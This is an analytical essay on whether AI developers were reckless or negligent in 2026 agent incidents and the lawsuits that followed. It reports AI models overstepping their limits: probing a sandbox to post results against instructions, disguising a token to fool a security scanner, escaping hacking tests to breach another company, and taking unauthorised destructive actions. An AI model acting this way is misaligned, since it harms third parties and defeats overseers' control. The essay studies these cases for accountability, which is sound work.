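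Negligence involves the same kind of risk, but a negligent person doesn't notice it and should. A driver who sees a red light and speeds through it is reckless, while one who misses the light because they are daydreaming is negligent. The code requires a gross deviation for negligence too, but in civil court a plaintiff generally has to show only that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

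Recklessness always concerns a particular harm. A company could be reckless about breaking into another firm's servers without being reckless about human lives. This matters because the accusations against AI developers range from a single break-in to the risk of human extinction.

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five developers, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Both suits are civil and rely on the state's unfair competition law, under which a court could rule against a developer without deciding whether it was reckless.

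### Four questions about a decision

The legal definition can be turned into four questions about any decision a developer makes:

- Did the developer know about the danger?
- How grave was the danger, given both its likelihood and the possible harm?
- Was a reasonable precaution available?
- Did some benefit justify going without that precaution?

The first question separates recklessness from negligence, and its answer depends on what people at the company actually knew. The other three are judged by an objective standard. As Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains, a defendant is reckless if a reasonable person would not have taken the risk, so a developer's sincere belief in its own reasons is not enough to avoid a finding of recklessness.

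The last question matters because some serious risks are worth taking. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's chief drafter, who gave the example of a surgeon who may perform an operation that could kill the patient if there is no safer option. But the patient normally agrees to the operation and stands to benefit from it, whereas Hugging Face did not agree to OpenAI's agent tests or stand to benefit from them.

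The definition has a gap that may matter for AI developers. *Opaque Recklessness* (Ferzan, 2001) describes people who know they are doing something risky but never think through the specific harm. A developer would fit this description if it knew an agent without safeguards was dangerous but never considered whom the agent might attack. Ferzan points out that the law would need a wider definition, or a new category, to treat such people as reckless.

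### Products sold to customers

Developers knew the agents they sold could cause damage by taking unauthorised actions. Anthropic had logged overeager actions by agents its staff used, and had described this tendency to overreach in its safety report on the model that later deleted PocketOS's data. The typical harm is serious but limited, such as a lost database or a day of disrupted business.

The developers also supplied precautions. Codex has a sandbox by default, and both Codex and Claude Code offer an automated reviewer. Anthropic defends its reviewer as doing better than tired users, and its experiment with paid testers supports this for clearly dangerous commands. A company that measures a known danger and chooses the safer of two defaults is not disregarding it. The defence is weaker for vague requests, where the reviewers missed most of the forbidden actions. Still, it is hard to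 call a poor safeguard a gross deviation while the developer is improving it.

Anthropic's bypass mode is harder to defend. The company knew how often people used it and could have required a sandbox. Outside an isolated container, the mode's main benefit is convenience. The warning users must accept does not protect a colleague whose database the agent deletes, and it shows that the company had thought about the danger.

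Such a colleague might have a reasonable claim for negligence. Recklessness would be hard to prove, because Anthropic advises against using the mode outside isolated environments, lets administrators disable it and has made a safer mode the default. There is too little evidence on Google's Antigravity to support either charge.

### Agents used inside the companies

The 2025 essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* gave the clearest early warning about internal agents. Based on a review of what companies had published, it raised the concern that they largely failed to monitor their own use of powerful unreleased models, even when those models wrote security-critical code or analysed safety tests. It compared AI companies to laboratories that study pathogens, as METR did, rather than to carmakers, which can drive a faulty prototype around their own campus without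 endangering pedestrians elsewhere.

According to the essay, companies should at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of deception and follow up on anything worrying. As models improve, companies should also add live controls that can intervene in the most urgent cases.

After this essay and METR's similar warning the same year, no large developer could plausibly claim to be unaware of the danger. OpenAI did act, and by March 2026 it monitored nearly all of its internal coding traffic, so "largely unmonitored" no longer described that part of its work. But its coverage of other internal agents was lower, and Anthropic extended monitoring to most of its other internal agents only after the summer's incidents. A company that responds to a warning slowly and incompletely may be negligent about the parts it missed. To call it reckless, critics would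 have to show that it knew about a particular gap and left it open without a good reason.

Mowshowitz's criticism in thezvi concerns a danger that OpenAI had already seen in tests. In one, its long-running internal model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and posted the results to GitHub. In another test, it disguised a login token so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

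Mowshowitz argues that a company would fire an employee who kept trying to get around its rules, and should treat such a model the same way. In his view, OpenAI's new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without changing its motivation. He thinks the right response might be to declare the training run a failure and start again, although he concedes this is "an extremely high and currently unreasonable bar".

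When OpenAI published its account of the trial, its employee Dean Ball wrote that the solution was "neither alarmism nor complacency", and recommended careful measurement, monitoring and openness. Another employee, who posts as roon, thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though this hurt its own research. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought it was bad that such a decision counted as good news.

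OpenAI knew about this danger and acted on it, so the charge of recklessness does not fit the internal trial. It paused the model, added a monitor and tests, and restored only limited access. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. A company that only patched individual failures would probably not have done that.

Mowshowitz's argument still matters for what OpenAI did next. Each escape a developer sees makes it harder to claim that another one was unforeseeable. OpenAI had probably seen a model break out of a sandbox before it restarted its hacking tests on July 7, because by the time it described the trial on July 20, it had been watching the restored model for some time.

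### Tests with the safeguards off

The most serious accusations concern tests. JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had shown what happens when "powerful AI agents are deployed without adequate safeguards", but the best-documented attacks came from agents that were being evaluated rather than deployed.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and alleges that the company broke its internal policies.

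Bonta also writes that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign it had understood would be reckless, while missing one would be at most negligent. The unfair competition law does not require his lawyers to choose between the two.

OpenAI's main defence is that it had to lower the safeguards to measure what its models could do, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Measuring this is a good reason to run such tests. Some critics want more testing, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the breach by calling for mandatory safety tests.

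The defence explains why the classifiers were missing but not why the monitor was, since a monitor could have run without interfering with the test. It also does not explain why staff let the test continue in June after they found agents moving through the research network.

The danger was also serious enough to count as substantial. An agent that escapes from a hacking test is already trying to break into something, and OpenAI was running at least tens of thousands of them. Nobody died, but the agents took control of another company's servers and stole its credentials. The evidence is therefore against OpenAI on three of the four questions. The remaining question is what the company knew, which depends partly on whose knowledge counts.

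Anthropic's failure was different. It knew about its models' tendencies, and it acknowledges that earlier system cards had described both of the alignment problems behind its incidents. Claims Journal reports that earlier in the year, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos to escape from a sandbox and send a message. The model did so and then, without being asked, worked out how to get broad internet access. But Anthropic believed that the environments Irregular had built were closed, and it relied largely on that one layer of protection without verifying it.

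That fits negligence better than recklessness, because the company did not know about the open connection that made the tests dangerous. The company comes close to Ferzan's description of someone who knows an activity is risky but has not thought through how it could go wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute took its risk more consciously. It deliberately left the internet connection open, had no monitor on the test, and started the test on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Realism was a legitimate reason for the open connection, but the institute had much less excuse for running an unmonitored hacking test with open internet access after that disclosure than OpenAI or Anthropic had for their tests before it. Too little is public about the Google and Meta tests to judge what either company knew.

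Developers also point out that they disclosed their incidents and paused their work. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made this argument to the Associated Press. He cited the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions.

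Those steps cannot change whether an earlier decision was reckless, because that depends on what OpenAI knew at the time. They are evidence against the broader charge that OpenAI is indifferent to the danger, especially since the August and September pauses delayed valuable work. OpenAI's response to the September escape counts against the company, although the harm was slight. Staff took hours to stop the work, even though OpenAI by then knew the danger and had a rule about stopping quickly.

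Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been open. According to his complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Pusateri answered that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office. The figure is hard to interpret because neither side has published a definition of losing control, so the incidents could include trivial lapses as well as serious attacks.

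Bonta asks the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, restore money that people lost and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also accuses the company of deceiving the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. OpenAI has admitted that the ExploitGym agents ran without chain-of-thought monitoring. If it made that promise about such tests, the promise was false. The deception claim could therefore succeed even if the recklessness claim failed, but it depends on the exact wording of OpenAI's statements.

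### Whether one team's warning is the company's knowledge

Some OpenAI staff knew well before the breach that agents were escaping, but the company says the leaders responsible for security incidents did not. Under the *Model Penal Code*, "person" can include a corporation. Because a corporation has no mind of its own, a court has to decide whose knowledge to attribute to it.

American law on what a company knows gives the critics some support. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, if the information matters to their work. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court went further and let jurors add together what different employees knew, which makes it harder for a company to protect itself by keeping its teams apart. The court reasoned that large organisations divide up information, and should not escape liability because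 no single employee had all of it.

The opposing argument is that recklessness requires conscious disregard, and several people who each know one harmless fact have not consciously disregarded anything. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to add up employees' knowledge in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC for roughly this reason. The *Model Penal Code* also limits corporate responsibility for most serious crimes to cases where the board or a senior manager authorised the conduct, took part in it or recklessly tolerated it.

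The outcome for OpenAI could depend on whether a court considers two teams' findings together or separately. In May, one team found that agents had reached the internet without permission. In June, security responders found that agents in a hacking test were moving through the research network. Together, these findings mean that agents were practising attacks and could get out to attack strangers. Each finding is less alarming alone. The May team may not have known about the hacking test, and the June responders may have believed that the agents could reach only OpenAI's own systems.

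If a court added the two together, it would find that OpenAI knew about the danger before restarting the tests on July 7. If the court required that one person with authority knew, the finding would depend on who approved the restart and what that person knew, neither of which OpenAI has published.

OpenAI can also argue that it responded, since it repaired the server before restarting the tests. A company that tries to remove a danger and fails is usually careless rather than reckless. But OpenAI restarted the tests without changing the model or adding a monitor on its reasoning.

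Negligence does not depend on this dispute, because it requires only that OpenAI should have known. A company that runs hacking agents on this scale needs a way for a researcher's warning to reach the people who can stop a test. The public evidence strongly supports a charge of civil negligence against OpenAI. Recklessness is plausible but unproven, and the company's internal records could settle the question.

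### The nonprofits' lawsuit

The nonprofits make a much broader accusation. On November 12, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

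They argue that the developers know that they cannot reliably control their systems and are making those systems more powerful anyway. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls frontier models "black boxes" that their makers do not fully understand, and maintains that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

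- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders to show that the companies know the danger. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In November 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

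These statements are good evidence that the leaders take the long-term danger seriously. A 25% chance of disaster is substantial by any ordinary standard, and so is a much smaller one, since no engineer would open a bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%.

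But these forecasts support a charge of recklessness only if the reckless act is continuing to develop frontier AI at all. They do not show that a developer handled a particular agent recklessly. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was estimating how AI would turn out overall, which depends on many companies and governments.

The evidence for that charge is mixed. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report supports the plaintiffs' claim that no reliable method of control exists, but METR also judged the present risk low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. The charge therefore fits companies' plans for much more capable models better than the agents they run now. "No realistic plan" is too strong, since the developers have monitors, release tests and a record of stopping work. However, no developer has shown that these will be enough for more capable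 models.

The suit also treats five very different defendants alike. The evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic is detailed, but there is much less about Google and Meta, and none of the major test incidents disclosed in summer 2026 involved SpaceX. A court that considered each company's conduct separately might reach a different conclusion about each.

The plaintiffs answer the developers' most common excuse by arguing in their complaint that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable". The developers would reply that if one developer stopped on its own, no one would be safer, because others would continue.

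### The argument from competition

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument in February 2026, when the company abandoned its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). The new policy promises openness and safety efforts that match those of rivals.

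Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. In this example, the invented scores show how well each of two companies does, and higher is better:

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

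Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Neither can fix this alone, but a binding agreement could.

Developers who believed they were in this position would ask for such an agreement, and several have. In June, Anthropic argued that everyone would benefit if developers could slow or briefly halt their most advanced work, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In late July, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

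On September 12, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

These calls make the argument more credible than it would be from companies that opposed every limit, but they require little sacrifice. The July statement asks for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, as Fortune (2026) explains, and does not commit anyone to slowing now. The calls also make it harder for the developers to deny knowing about the danger, because a company that wants everyone to slow down for safety's sake is admitting that the current pace is more dangerous than it would like.

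Developers face legal and political obstacles to an agreement to slow down. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. In September, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

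But the law does not stop a company from acting alone. The subscribers themselves accept that each developer may slow its own work for safety. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

The argument is also about the pace of development, but most of the failures in 2026 had little to do with pace. If OpenAI had ended one hacking test in June, it would have lost a measurement but not the lead. Anthropic could have checked that Irregular's environments were sealed, and its research would not have slowed noticeably. In the example's terms, suppose a safeguard takes 0.1 points from a company but spares it an expected loss of 0.5 points from incidents. The company then does better with the safeguard whatever its rival does, so there is no dilemma.

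Monitoring does take a good deal of computing power, unlike a simple check. Yet OpenAI expanded its monitoring without waiting for its rivals, paused training in August and still released Astra on September 3. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for the missing safeguards behind the summer's attacks.

Pusateri offers a related defence, complaining that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found. This has some force against a charge of recklessness, because conduct that is normal in an industry is harder to call a gross deviation, but it has less against negligence. In 1932, an American court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

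The competition argument is strongest on the nonprofits' broadest charge, which concerns whether one company should stop building more capable models altogether. A company that stopped for years might lose its influence over how others build them. But the same argument would excuse every developer, leaving nobody responsible for a risk they create together. The people who bear that risk have not agreed to it. Competition is a good reason for governments to set binding rules, but it does much less to justify any single developer's decision to continue.

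OpenAI's own policy weakens the argument further. In September, Lehane wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard, "as we have done before", and he did not make this conditional on what rivals do. If OpenAI can stop alone when a risk is unacceptable, competition cannot be its reason for continuing. It has to defend each decision to continue by arguing that the risk was acceptable, which would be very difficult for the tests it restarted on July 7.
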